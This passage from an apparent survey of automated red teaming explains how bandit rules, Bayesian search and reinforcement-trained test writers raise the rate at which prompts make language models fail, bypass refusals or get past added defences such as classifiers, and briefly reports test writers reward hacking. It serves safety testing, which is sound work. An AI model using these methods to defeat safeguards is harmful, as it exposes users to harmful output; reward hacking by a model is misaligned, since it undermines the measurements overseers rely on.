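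The method also works on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Lee and colleagues tested it with a pool of 79,072 image descriptions written by OPT-66B. With 5,000 queries, the selection version found failures in 27.6% of tests and the editing version in 71.3%, compared with 5.5% for random choice and 47.9% for the fine-tuned generator. Both versions had a Self-BLEU of about 52, far below the generator's 71.1. The pool held about 4,400 failures, so a perfect selector could have reached 87%, and selection was again far below that limit.

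### How far the results carry over

Almost all of these experiments look for offensive language, and the image test looks for sexual content. Both suit the method, because whether a reply is offensive depends a good deal on the subject and on particular words, which sentence embeddings capture and word replacement can change. A chatbot that gives up a correct answer about Jupiter fails for a different reason, which may depend on how a conversation develops over several turns. These results don't show how well changing three words would find such a failure. Hong and colleagues note that the method searches only word replacements in a given pool of prompts. If the pool contains nothing like the conversation that makes the target fail, the search will not reach it.

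Edited texts can also read oddly. One published test case begins "her preferred color is pink", which few people would write to a chatbot. Lee and colleagues tried adding a fluency term to the quantity that the search maximises, based on *perplexity*, which is lower when a language model assigns a text a higher probability. On Empathetic Dialogues, average perplexity fell from 133 to 94, with no loss in discovery rate or variety. But they did this only for the selection version, which chooses among texts that people had written. The edit version needs a fluency term more, and it is unknown how much adding one there would reduce discovery rate or variety.

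Most of the targets gave the same reply to an input every time, so one query was enough to show whether the input fails. For the dialogue models other than the two GPT-3.5 chatbots, Lee and colleagues used *greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next word, and the GPT-3 continuations were fixed recordings. Commercial chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, and Broadwater and Broadwater found many prompts that failed only after passing several times. With such a target, a single pass would lower the forecast for a whole group of similar inputs that sometimes fail.

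The target models date from about 2020 to 2023, and there appears to be no published re-run of Bayesian red teaming on newer ones. The closest evidence comes from Google DeepMind's *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which also searches a pool with a Gaussian process but uses a different acquisition function. It sets aside every input whose forecast, plus a margin for uncertainty, falls short of the failure threshold, then tests the remaining input with the most uncertain forecast.

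The target was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a failure was a wrong answer to a question. Each search had 100 queries, and the results are averages over ten runs. On StrategyQA, whose questions require unstated reasoning steps, selection found failures in 48.0% of tests, compared with 17.3% for random choice. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the rates were 30.0% and 7.0%. Selection needed about three or four tests to find the first failure, while random choice needed nine to twelve. Learning from similar inputs therefore still helps with a much stronger model and a very different kind of failure, at least when the model's answers are deterministic, as they were here too.

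The extra failures were more alike. On a measure of how widely the embeddings of the failures spread, selection scored about 0.7 on both sets of questions, and random choice scored 1.0. Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write new questions modelled on inputs that the surrogate predicted would fail. These questions produced more varied failures but fewer of them, 40.3% on StrategyQA and 27.7% on GSM8K. Lee and colleagues had found many more failures by searching outside the pool, but they had 20,000 queries and some of their pools ran short. A pool is much less likely to run out with 100 queries.

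The same approach found failures in newer and stronger target models, though less often. When the program also chose a topic for each new question, GPT-5 failed on 18.9% of the StrategyQA-style questions, compared with 5.1% of those that Gemini 3 Pro wrote without guidance. For GSM8K-style questions, the rates were 16.8% and 3.2%. The size of the gain is uncertain because the unguided baseline gave odd results. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 30.3% of the unguided StrategyQA-style questions, while the smaller Gemma 3 failed on only 20.5% and Qwen3 on 15.2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed only slightly more often on the guided questions, at 33.0%.

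## Dividing the budget among risk categories and test strategies

Bayesian red teaming predicts the results of individual inputs. A red team can also learn at a coarser level by counting how often each risk category or test strategy has led to failures and using the counts to choose the next one. This method needs no embeddings or candidate pool, so it suits systems in which a language model writes each test shortly before the target answers it.

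### The bandit problem

A *bandit* method divides trials among options while learning their success rates. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a term for a slot machine. A gambler with a fixed number of coins faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and each coin used to learn that a machine pays poorly can't be played on a better one. In red teaming, the machines are risk categories or strategies, the coins are queries, and a payout is a failure by the target model.

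Suppose a red team has 12 categories and 1,000 queries. In one category 20% of tests fail, and in each of the other 11, 1% do. Splitting the queries evenly finds about 26 failures. A red team that knew the rates in advance would test only the category with the 20% rate and find about 200. The difference of about 174 failures is the *regret* of the even split, and a good bandit rule keeps regret small.

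How the budget is divided matters only if failure rates differ among categories or strategies. If 3% of tests failed in every category, any division of 1,000 queries among them would find about 30 failures.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling can choose categories as well as single inputs. It keeps a distribution of plausible failure rates for each category, which narrows as results come in. The usual choice is a *Beta distribution*. Beta(a, b) is a curve over all rates θ between 0 and 1, with a height proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1) and an average of a/(a + b). Beta(1, 1) is flat, so before any test every rate is equally plausible. If a category then has f failures in n tests, the probability of that result at a rate of θ is proportional to θ^f × (1 − θ)^(n−f). Multiplying the flat curve by this gives

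Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1).

Before each test, the program draws a random rate from each category's distribution and tests the category with the highest draw. Zhang and colleagues use this rule in CART, a Microsoft Research system that begins each round by reading past results and choosing a category.

Suppose a chatbot has abandoned a correct answer about astronomy in 6 of 20 tests and a correct answer about tax law in neither of 2 tests. The failure rate for astronomy has the distribution Beta(7, 15), with an average of 32%, and the rate for tax law has Beta(1, 3), with an average of 25%. The average for tax law is well above 0 because two passes are weak evidence of a low failure rate. A category with a 30% failure rate would pass two tests in a row about half the time.

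The chance that a draw from Beta(1, 3) exceeds a given rate x is (1 − x)³. Averaging this over all the values of x that Beta(7, 15) can produce gives

(15 × 16 × 17) / (22 × 23 × 24) = 0.34.

The next test therefore goes to tax law about a third of the time. If the model keeps passing the tax law tests, the chance of selecting that category falls to 13% after five passes in total and to 3.5% after ten. A rule that always tested the category with the highest observed failure rate would never test tax law again.

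The random draws also help when a red team sends tests in batches. Ten separate draws will usually spread a batch over several categories, whereas a rule without randomness picks the same category ten times unless someone adjusts it.

### Upper confidence bounds and epsilon-greedy

Thompson sampling has two common rivals. An *upper confidence bound* (UCB) rule gives each option a score of

observed failure rate + c√(ln n / nᵢ),

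where n is the number of tests so far, nᵢ is the number spent on this option, and c sets how strongly the rule favours options with few tests. It then tests the option with the highest score. With c = 2, astronomy scores 0.30 + 0.79 = 1.09 and tax law scores 0 + 2.49 = 2.49, so the rule tests tax law. It would go on doing so until tax law had 11 passes, and only then return to astronomy.

*Epsilon-greedy* picks an option at random with probability ε and otherwise tests the option with the highest observed failure rate. Suppose ε is 0.3 and the two categories are tax law and astronomy. As long as astronomy has the higher failure rate, tax law gets 15% of the tests on average, whether the model has passed two tax law tests or two hundred. The rule therefore wastes queries on options that many tests have shown to have low failure rates, and gives no extra queries to options that have had few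 tests.

### How many tests it takes to rank the rules

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025) compared these rules in *RedTWIZ* while preparing for the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, in which teams tested AI coding assistants with a limited number of conversations. Each trial began with 200 conversations that cycled through seven strategies in turn (*round-robin* order). One of four rules then divided another 200 among the strategies. The table gives the percentage of this second 200 that ended in failure.

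| Rule | Llama 3.1 8B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amazon Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 78.0% | 29.0% | 80.0% |
| Epsilon-greedy (ε = 0.3) | 85.0% | 57.0% | 85.0% |
| UCB (c = 2) | 84.0% | 65.5% | 87.5% |
| Thompson sampling | 84.0% | 70.5% | 87.0% |

Feedback clearly helped against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where Thompson sampling found 141 failures and round-robin found 58. The relative gap is smaller if the first 200 conversations are included. Assuming those produced failures at the round-robin rate, the totals over 400 conversations are about 199 and 116.

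On the other two targets, the three rules that use feedback are too close to rank from the table. Their rates are within 2.5 percentage points of one another, while the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 3.6 points. Telling a true rate of 85% from one of 87% would take about 2,400 conversations per rule. Against Claude, Thompson sampling's lead of 13.5 points over epsilon-greedy is nearly three standard errors, but that calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the conversations as independent. Luck early in a run can affect a rule's later choices, so a fair ranking needs several runs of each rule.

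The gain over round-robin on Llama is doubtful too. Horal and colleagues report 156 failures for round-robin, or 78%, but their counts for the seven strategies add up to 164, or 82%. The corrected gain is only two or three points. Round-robin left little room for improvement, since six of the seven strategies succeeded in at least 79% of the round-robin conversations.

The rules differed much more in how they divided the conversations among strategies. On Llama, epsilon-greedy gave one strategy 147 of the 200 conversations, and Thompson sampling gave the same strategy 121 and never used two of the others. UCB gave no strategy more than 57. The team chose UCB for the competition partly because it kept using all the strategies, which is a sound reason even when the failure rates don't show which rule is better.

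They then added a second bandit to choose among ten topics for each conversation. UCB split the conversations almost evenly, giving each topic between 8.7% and 11.6%, because with so few tests per topic its bonus for little-tested options outweighed the differences in observed rates. Epsilon-greedy had the highest overall rate, 87.5% against 84% for round-robin, and the team adopted it for topics. That 3.5-point gap is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it.

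Against one of the five assistants in the competition's second tournament, the planner used one strategy 111 times with a 25% success rate and another only 69 times with a 44% success rate, although a bandit should have favoured the second. One likely explanation is that the planner learned from the team's own judges, while these success rates follow the organisers' annotation rules. A bandit sends its queries wherever its judge finds failures, whether or not they count as failures in the final scoring.

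### Choosing among hundreds of millions of combinations

Counting failures per option works when each option gets at least a handful of tests. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has far too many options for that. It draws on a public collection of 50,500 requests that a model should refuse and 13,311 tactics that people have used to get around refusals. Each instruction to the language model that writes the tests combines one request with one tactic, so there are about 672 million possible instructions. In 10,000 tests, a bandit that kept a separate count for each instruction would almost never try the same one twice.

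They used a *contextual bandit*, which predicts an option's success from its features and so can learn about options it has never tried. The program reduces the embedding of each request and each tactic to ten numbers, and a neural network with 2,201 weights reads the resulting 20 numbers and predicts whether the test will succeed. For each test, the program goes through these steps:

1. It draws 500 combinations at random.
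2. The network gives each combination an expected score and an uncertainty.
3. The program draws one score per combination from the corresponding bell curve and picks the highest, as in Thompson sampling.
4. The test writer turns the chosen combination into a test, the target answers it, and the judge returns 1 or 0.
5. The program adjusts the network's weights to fit the new result. If the test succeeded, it never uses that combination again.

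This resembles the surrogate models used to choose finished inputs, but it chooses the ingredients of a test, which another model then writes.

The uncertainty depends on how much past tests have already revealed about the weights behind a prediction. For a network with a single weight, it would be

variance = λg² / (λ + Σgᵢ²),

where g measures how strongly the prediction depends on the weight, the sum runs over past tests, and λ is a setting. Suppose g is 1 and the program has run ten tests that also have a g of 1. With λ = 1 the variance is 1/11, which gives a standard deviation of 0.30. With λ = 0.01 the standard deviation is 0.03. A high λ therefore keeps the draws spread out and the search exploring, and a low λ soon makes it follow the network's best guess.

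Zymet and colleagues compared an exploring version (λ = 1) and an exploiting version (λ = 0.1 or 0.01) with random combination. All three used the same texts, test writer, judge and filter for off-topic tests, and differed only in how they selected combinations. Each search ran 10,000 tests.

| Target | Random: discovery rate | Exploring: discovery rate | Exploiting: discovery rate | Random: distinct requests | Exploring: distinct requests | Exploiting: distinct requests |
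|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% | 2,408 | 3,021 | 2,613 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 864 | 1,321 | 1,052 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% | 1,763 | 2,240 | 1,900 |

The last three columns show how many different requests appeared among the successful tests. On Llama-3-70B, the exploiting version found five times as many failures as random combination, 4,500 against 876. But those failures covered only 1,052 different requests, 22% more than random combination did. Each successful request appeared about four times on average, with different tactics. The exploring version found a third as many failures as the exploiting version, but they covered 1,321 different requests.

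The better version therefore depends on the red team's goal. The exploring version did best on all three targets at finding which requests the target will wrongly answer. The exploiting version is better for finding many ways of getting the same kind of answer, for instance to train a defence. Its successes on Llama-3-70B used 2,933 different tactics, compared with 1,414 for the exploring version. Its successful tests were also more alike in meaning, with an average similarity of 0.35, compared with about 0.26 for the other two versions.

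Using three tactics per instruction eased this trade-off. On Mistral-7B, an exploiting search with three tactics found 5,414 failures covering 3,663 requests, more requests than any single-tactic search covered.

What the network learns about one target partly carries over to another. Zymet and colleagues trained it for 10,000 tests on Mistral-7B and then used it, without further training, for 5,000 tests on Llama-3-70B. The exploiting version found failures in 25.4% of those tests, almost three times the random rate but well short of the 45.0% it reached by learning on Llama itself. A red team that can make only a limited number of queries to its target could therefore do some of the training on a model it can query more.

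The network also learned faster and found more failures with embeddings from a model trained to place texts of similar meaning close together than with those from BERT, an older general language model without that training.

### When the past record is out of date

A red team with a fixed set of tests may already have a record of how well each one worked on earlier targets. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* shows when such a record is enough. As described earlier, running its 30 strategies in order of past success did far better than running them in random order. The researchers then tried adding two other sources of information to the record.

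The first is a language model's judgement. GPT-4o reads the goal of the test, a description of each strategy, a description of the target and the past success rates, and ranks all 30 strategies for that goal. The second is feedback from the goals that the red team has already tested on the same target. Each strategy starts with the distribution

Beta(5p + 1, 5(1 − p) + 1),

where p is its past success rate, so the old record counts for as much as five new tests. For example, a strategy that used to succeed 80% of the time starts at Beta(5, 2), with an average of 71%. Three failures in a row take it to Beta(5, 5), with an average of 50%. For each goal, the program draws one rate per strategy, sorts the strategies by their draws, and tries them in that order until one succeeds or five have failed.

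A fourth method combines all three sources. It scores each strategy by its place in GPT-4o's ranking, from 30 points for the top strategy to 1 for the bottom, and adds the logarithm of (1 + successes)/(1 + failures). Ten successes without a failure add only 2.4 points, so feedback can move a strategy only a few places up or down.

The researchers first tested GPT-5.2 without an added defence, then with one of three defences. One tries to reconstruct the real intent of a request, another checks the model's behaviour for consistency, and the third uses a classifier to detect harmful content. The past success rates are those the red team had before a defence was added. Each cell gives the percentage of the 100 goals reached on the first attempt and within five attempts, rounded to a whole number.

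| Defence added to GPT-5.2 | Past record only | Record and GPT-4o | Record and feedback | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 / 77 | 39 / 79 | 43 / 78 | 44 / 80 |
| Intent reconstruction | 12 / 62 | 31 / 67 | 25 / 62 | 39 / 67 |
| Consistency check | 27 / 51 | 27 / 54 | 26 / 55 | 28 / 55 |
| Classifier | 3 / 19 | 5 / 28 | 5 / 25 | 14 / 35 |

With no added defence, choosing strategies by their past record alone achieved 77% of the goals within five attempts, and the other methods added at most three percentage points. The past record was much less useful once the classifier was added. The strategy that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, the one that had ranked seventh became the best, and success within five attempts dropped to 19%. Feedback raised success from 19% to 25% without GPT-4o, and from 28% to 35% with it.

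Under intent reconstruction, feedback raised first-attempt success from 12% to 25% but left success within five attempts at 62%. The strategies that worked were apparently already among the first five in the old order, and feedback only moved them earlier. That still saves queries, because the red team stops at the first success. Under the consistency check, feedback barely changed first-attempt success and raised success within five attempts by at most four percentage points.

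Feedback can also lower success when the record is still accurate. It reduced first-attempt success from 92% to 86% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59% to 50% on Gemma-4-26B. Thompson sampling keeps trying other strategies in case they are better, but here the top-ranked strategy was usually already the best. The success rates in the record came from 50 earlier goals but were given the weight of only five tests, so the draws varied more than the evidence justified. A larger weight would have reduced the loss on these two targets but slowed the correction on GPT-5.2 with a classifier.

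The order of the goals also affects success, because each result changes what the red team tries next. Across five orders, success within five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points with Thompson sampling and by at most 2 with the combined method. Differences of one or two points between the table's columns are therefore too small to rely on.

Ranking with GPT-4o took about 11,900 tokens per goal, while the tests themselves took about 3,400 on GPT-5.2. About 90% of the tokens GPT-4o read were repeated text from a cache, which providers usually bill at a discount. Feedback needs no extra model calls, and it cut the tokens used for tests on GPT-5.2 by about 30%.

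Feedback is much more valuable when a team has no record of which strategies have worked. Starting from flat distributions on GPT-5.2, Thompson sampling reached 40% of goals on the first attempt and 64% within five, compared with 5% and 19% for the random order and 20% and 55% for GPT-4o's ranking. Its first-attempt rate was slightly higher than the 36% from sorting by past success, so a team without a record should probably start testing and learn from the results instead of measuring every strategy first.

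### Selection or a better test writer?

In the scheduling experiments, every method used the same 30 strategies, so the differences between columns come from the order alone. Many published comparisons, including the evaluation of CART, change several things at once.

CART first tests each of the 12 risk categories once. After that, Thompson sampling picks a category based on each one's counts of failures and passes, and the program draws a strategy at random from a library of 12. The bandit therefore learns which categories produce failures but not which strategies work. A mild failure raises a category's chance of being picked as much as a severe one does. About one test in four starts from a known case, regardless of the counts.

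In a run of 99 rounds, the program tested each of the 12 categories once and found no failures. From round 13, when the first failure came, it sent 58 of the remaining 87 tests to two categories, which would have received about 15 under an even split. The other ten categories had about four tests each, including the first scan, which is too few to show that the model is safe there.

Zhang and colleagues ran CART against seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They used three collections of known cases, with 76 from threat frameworks, 760 from benchmarks of harmful requests and 3,254 for agents. Each run had 1,000 rounds with the first two collections and 3,200 with the third. As a baseline, they replayed the stored prompts unchanged and scored the answers with the same judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. CART had a higher discovery rate than replay for every target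 that had a baseline. For GLM-5.2 on the harm benchmarks, the gain was 15 percentage points. On the agent cases, CART found many failures in every target, while replay found almost none.

These gains cannot be credited to adaptation alone, because the replay reuses old prompts, while in CART Claude Opus 4.8 writes a new test every round, using a strategy, earlier results and instructions to vary the test. A strong writer might have found many more failures than the old prompts did, even with categories in round-robin order. In a separate experiment with Kimi K2.6 as the target and Gemini as the judge, changing only the test writer raised the discovery rate from 9.7% to 77.0%.

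The two sides also tested for different failures. The benchmark prompts are harmful requests or malicious tasks, whereas CART's categories include hallucination and refusing harmless requests. On that collection, CART's failure rates were highest in categories like these and among the lowest in resisting attempts to bypass refusals. Part of the gain therefore comes from looking for failures that the replay hardly tested. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison does not isolate what each component contributes. A run with the same writer and categories, but with tests split evenly among the categories, would show what Thompson sampling adds.

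The evaluation by Zhou and colleagues has a similar problem. In their system, a language model chooses strategies using a running record of each one's success rate and cost. The rival methods in the comparison mentioned earlier used different strategies and refined tests differently, so the comparison shows that the whole system works but not how much the record contributes.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) did separate the two effects. It trained ten versions of a small test writer, each specialised in one style of writing, and used a bandit to choose among them. For comparison, it also ran the system with an untrained writer that received the style as an instruction, and with each style chosen equally often. The table gives the share of test requests that succeeded on the first attempt against Llama-3.1-8B.

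| Test writer | Even choice of styles | Choice by bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38.5% | 50.9% |
| Trained | 55.8% | 58.7% |

The bandit added 12.4 points with the untrained writer but only 2.9 with the trained ones. The test set had 104 requests, so 2.9 points is three requests, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Once every style worked fairly well, the choice among them mattered little, as with the seven strategies on Llama in the competition tests.

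### How many queries Red-Bandit needs

Compared with rival systems, Red-Bandit did worse with one attempt per request and better with ten. Its strongest rival was Atoxia, a trained test writer that does not adapt to the target. Atoxia had higher first-attempt success on five of six targets, including GPT-4o, where it succeeded on 48.2% of requests, compared with 29.8% for Red-Bandit with a UCB rule. Within ten attempts, Red-Bandit was ahead on all six, with 93.3% against 82.4% on GPT-4o. On HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, the UCB version beat every rival on three of six targets with ten attempts per request and on five of six with twenty.

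With one attempt on each of 104 requests, a bandit tests each style only about ten times, too few to find the best one. Ziakas and colleagues say that with a tight budget the bandit may not settle on the best style. They report only one and ten attempts per request in this comparison, so Red-Bandit overtakes Atoxia somewhere between the two.

Red-Bandit's lead at ten attempts may come mostly from having ten different styles to try, rather than from learning. A method that succeeded 29.8% of the time without learning would succeed within ten independent attempts on 97% of requests, more than Red-Bandit's 93.3%. By the same calculation, Atoxia should have reached 99.9%, but it reached only 82.4%. Its attempts on a given request must have tended to fail together, probably because they were alike. Choosing evenly among the styles over ten attempts would have tested whether variety explains Red-Bandit's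 lead, but the ablation covered only the first attempt.

High success rates after many attempts are hard to interpret for the same reason. Zymet and colleagues report that, with up to 150 attempts per goal, their system reached 100% of HarmBench's goals on Mistral-7B and 93.4% on Llama-3-70B, more than any rival they list. A method with a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach 95% of goals in 150 attempts. Their comparison with random combination, at one result per test, is much better evidence that the bandit works.

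Ziakas and colleagues also suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model, since the styles it chooses most often should be those the model handles worst. With the budgets they used, the diagnosis depended on which bandit rule chose the tests. For GPT-3.5-turbo, epsilon-greedy used one style in 71% of its tests, while UCB used that style in 10%. UCB used another style most, in 35% of its tests, but epsilon-greedy used that one in only 6%. The two rules also gave different results for GPT-4o. An early success can make epsilon-greedy keep choosing a style that is merely good enough, leaving too few tests of the other styles to show whether the model handles them worse. Testing every style equally often on the same requests is a better way to find the one the model handles worst.

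## Training a model to write the tests

A red team can also use test results to train a language model so that more of the inputs it writes make the target model fail. The trained model needs no candidate pool, because it writes new inputs itself.

### Three families of test writers

*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang et al.) sorts methods for writing tests into three families by how they use the target model.

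Methods in the *prior knowledge* family don't query the target before the test. People write the tests, or they ask a ready-made language model to write them, perhaps with a few examples. For the chatbot that changes its answer from Jupiter to Saturn, the instruction might be to challenge the assistant's answer. Every target gets the same tests, so these methods take little work for each new target, but they can't adapt to it.

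Methods that use *offline interaction* learn from the target's answers to inputs that the test-writing model didn't choose. Researchers usually collect the target's answers to a large set of messages and train a model to predict the message from the answer. Given a desired answer, such as "I made a mistake", the trained model then writes a message that might have led to it. The fine-tuned generator that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline is also an offline method, since it learned from answers to a pool of questions it had not written. In another version, a ready-made model reads the target's earlier replies in the conversation and writes the next message, with no further training.

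Methods that use *online interaction* learn from the target's answers to the writer's own tests. Few of the writer's tests succeed at first, but its training data soon concentrate on the kind of message that makes this particular target fail.

### The online training loop

Huang and colleagues call their online method EMBER. Its writer is Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and each step of training works like this:

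1. The writer receives the goal and the start of a conversation, such as the question about planets and the correct answer.
2. It writes 32 versions of the user's next message.
3. The target answers each version, and the judge or a program scores the answers.
4. The training program makes messages that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

The size of each change depends on the test's *advantage*,

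A = (r − μ)/σ,

where r is the test's score, μ the average score in its group and σ the group's standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 messages succeed and each success scores 1, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed attempt −0.58. If only one message succeeds, its advantage is 5.57, so a rare success has a much stronger effect on the writer. The program also caps how far one update can profit from changing the probability of any word, so that 32 results cannot remake the writer. This procedure is known as GRPO, and the experiments used a variant of it.

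If all 32 messages get the same score, every advantage is zero and the writer learns nothing. With yes-or-no scores and a 1% chance of success per message, this happens in about 72% of groups, and at 0.1% in 97%. Tava measured the effect in the training runs described earlier, which used groups of 16. At the start, about 4% of tests succeeded and only 39% of groups gave the writer anything to learn from. By the end, 89% did.

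Graded scores reduce this problem. Huang and colleagues wanted to find out when a target gives in to a false correction, so they based the writer's reward on the probability that the target would say "I made a mistake" or something similar. That probability can rise well before the target says the words. But measuring it requires grey-box access, so a team that sees only outputs would need a judge that returns graded scores. The talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* describes the same difficulty with very rare behaviours. The speaker's team samples from a separate model to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, and uses that bound as a smoother reward.

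EMBER also makes the writer state a strategy in a short phrase before it writes the message. The probability of a message x is then

P(x) = Σₛ P(s) · P(x | s),

where s runs over the strategies. For the planet question, one strategy might be to ask for clarification and another to challenge the answer. Without the split, 32 samples may be 32 wordings of one idea. With it, the writer can vary the idea first, and training can favour a whole strategy at once. A penalty discourages messages that don't follow the format.

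The same loop can train a writer on conversations. The writer and the target take turns, the conversation is scored at the end, and the program adjusts only the writer's words. Trying 32 second messages after each of 32 first messages would take 1,056 calls to the target, so EMBER continues each conversation in only one way, which takes 64 calls. In an early version, the writer sent the same message every turn and the target repeated its reply, so the researchers added a penalty for word sequences shared by consecutive turns.

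Some researchers train the test-writing model on pairs of tests instead of groups, shifting it towards the better of two tests for the same goal. *FuzzingRL* (2026) applies this to models that answer questions about images. Its test writer uses images from 24 subcategories and eight styles of questioning so that its questions start out broad. Training then shifts it towards questions the target gets wrong. GPT-4o scores the answers when it is confident, and a person scores the rest.

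### How often the trained writers succeed

Huang and colleagues tested the three families on five open models. In the false-correction task, the target has answered a factual question correctly and fails if it gives in when the user objects. The 73 cases came from a public benchmark. The forgotten-preference task used 20 conversations in which the user had mentioned a preference or restriction. In one, the user had mentioned a shellfish allergy. The trained writer asked for easy seafood dishes to make at home, and the target suggested garlic butter shrimp. The researchers also ran a task on harmful content, where online training had its highest success rates.

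The offline writer learned from 140,000 public conversations for each target. The table gives the percentage of tests that made the target fail. For online training, it shows the better of two versions, one that writes a single message and one that writes two.

| Target model | False correction: fixed tests | False correction: offline | False correction: online | Forgotten preference: fixed tests | Forgotten preference: offline | Forgotten preference: online |
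|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.6 | 23.3 | 58.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.9 | 51.6 | 40.0 | 0.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 6.5 | 51.6 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.0 | 14.2 | 43.8 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.4 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |

Online training averaged 45% on false corrections, 19% on forgotten preferences and 77% on harmful content. These averages slightly overstate its performance because they use the better version for each target. On false corrections, the one-message version averaged 42% and the two-message version 39%.

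The online writer did far better than the other methods on false corrections for every target. The fixed tests almost never worked on the four newer models, and the same small model without training succeeded in only about 2% of tests. Much of the gain must therefore come from training on the target's answers.

On forgotten preferences, however, the fixed tests found failures at a higher average rate than the online writer (25% against 19%) and beat it on three of the five models. They used only 20 queries per target. The online writer did better on the two largest Qwen3 models, but the fixed tests have only 20 cases, so their 5% is a single failure. A red team should therefore run the fixed tests it already has before it trains a model to write new ones.

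Huang and colleagues say online training takes a few thousand queries. Their settings imply about 7,000 for false corrections (73 cases, 32 messages each, three passes), about 1,900 for forgotten preferences, and about 18,000 for the harmful-content task, which has 574 goals and one pass. Writing two messages instead of one doubles the number of queries.

The researchers trained the writer on the same 73 cases they used to measure it. That is reasonable for finding this target's failures, but it doesn't show how well the writer would do on new questions. An ablation gives some idea. When the researchers trained the writer on one case, for as many steps as they had used for all 73, it still succeeded on about 30% of tests on average, though the result depended heavily on which case they chose. They also switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning and cut answers off at 128 tokens, so the rates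 may not hold for the same models in normal use.

### Which parts of the training matter

Huang and colleagues ran their ablations on the false-correction task with Mistral as the target. With no instructions, the writer had only the reward to guide it and succeeded less than 10% of the time. Stating the goal raised this to about 40%, and adding the split between strategy and message raised it to almost 80%. Including example strategies in the instructions didn't help, perhaps because the model had already learned them. The 80% is hard to reconcile with the 58% in the main results for the same target, so the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

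Going from one message to three lowered both the writer's success rate and the number of failures it found per query. The researchers suspect that with more messages it is harder to work out which one led to a success, and that the untrained writer tends to use direct approaches rather than ones that take several turns to set up. The effect differs by task, though. Two messages did better than one against all five targets on forgotten preferences, but much worse against four of the five on harmful content.

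A larger writer didn't help. Qwen3-8B averaged 49% on three targets, and Qwen3-4B averaged 52%. A red team can therefore test a model with a writer one eighth its size, as Huang and colleagues did when they tested Qwen3 32B.

### Sharing the cost among goals

An offline writer can serve many goals, because researchers can give it any answer they want the tested model to give. Huang and colleagues used the same offline writer for all three tasks but trained a new online writer for each, so they argue that online training for one goal can't be reused for another. They suggest that offline methods could be more efficient for more than 100 goals.

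Their figure depends on how many queries each online writer needs. At 140,000 offline queries, 100 goals works out at 1,400 each. At the 7,000 that their false-correction settings imply, the two methods would cost the same at 20 goals. But this counts only the preparation, and an offline writer also needs more tests to find each failure. Suppose the red team wants F failures for each of k goals. With the average success rates on false corrections, the cost in queries per goal is

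offline: 140,000/k + F/0.10,

online: 7,000 + F/0.45.

To find 100 failures per goal, offline training uses fewer queries than online training once there are about 23 goals. For 500 failures per goal, the threshold is about 45 goals. Above 900 failures per goal, offline training never uses fewer queries, however many goals there are, because its extra tests take more queries than an online writer's whole training. These figures assume that the offline writer works for every goal, but it found no failures on forgotten preferences.

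Online training can also be shared across goals if the writer receives the goal as input. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained writers this way, first on past conversations and then on the target's answers to the writers' tests. One task covered 3,600 goals based on common misconceptions, such as the belief that matadors' capes are red because the colour angers bulls. A test succeeded if the target's answer supported the misconception. Within 25 tries per goal, the writer succeeded on 85% of goals, compared with 82% for a writer trained only on past conversations. If the tries are independent, 85% within 25 tries requires an average success rate of only about 7% per try, so these figures aren't comparable with the 45% from Huang and colleagues.

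Training on many goals may also produce better tests. In early experiments, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that training for a single goal usually produced simpler tests and more *reward hacking*, in which the test-writing model learns to earn a high score without causing the failure the score is meant to measure.

### Writers that settle on one pattern

Online training tends to leave the writer producing one kind of test. For Qwen3-8B, every one-message test from the trained writer repeated an answer, called it wrong and demanded an admission. Against Mistral, every test stated a different answer as fact. By contrast, most tests in the fixed benchmark fell into three patterns. Huang and colleagues note that the offline writer produced more varied tests than the online writers.

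The pattern is useful to a developer because it describes a weakness that holds across dozens of questions. But it gives poor coverage, and researchers have tried several remedies besides the novelty rewards described earlier.

Huang and colleagues trained separate test-writing models on separate examples. These models learned different patterns, some of which rarely worked on the full set of cases. Each additional one also needs its own training queries.

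Li and colleagues train a series of writers and penalise each new one for writing what its predecessors would have written. The reward for a test x aimed at an answer y becomes

log P(target answers y | x) − λ log P(earlier writers write x | y).

Suppose λ is 0.5. A familiar test with a target term of −0.2 and an earlier-writer term of −4 gets −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. A new kind of test with terms of −1 and −30 gets −1 + 15 = 14, so training moves the next writer towards it even though it works less well. On ordinary web text, where the goal was to make the target produce a given passage, the first writer mostly learned to ask the target to repeat the passage, and later writers learned other ways. The combined set had a lower average score than the first writer alone, but its best test out of 25 scored higher. The variety therefore helps a red team that has several tries per goal but lowers the expected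 score with a single try.

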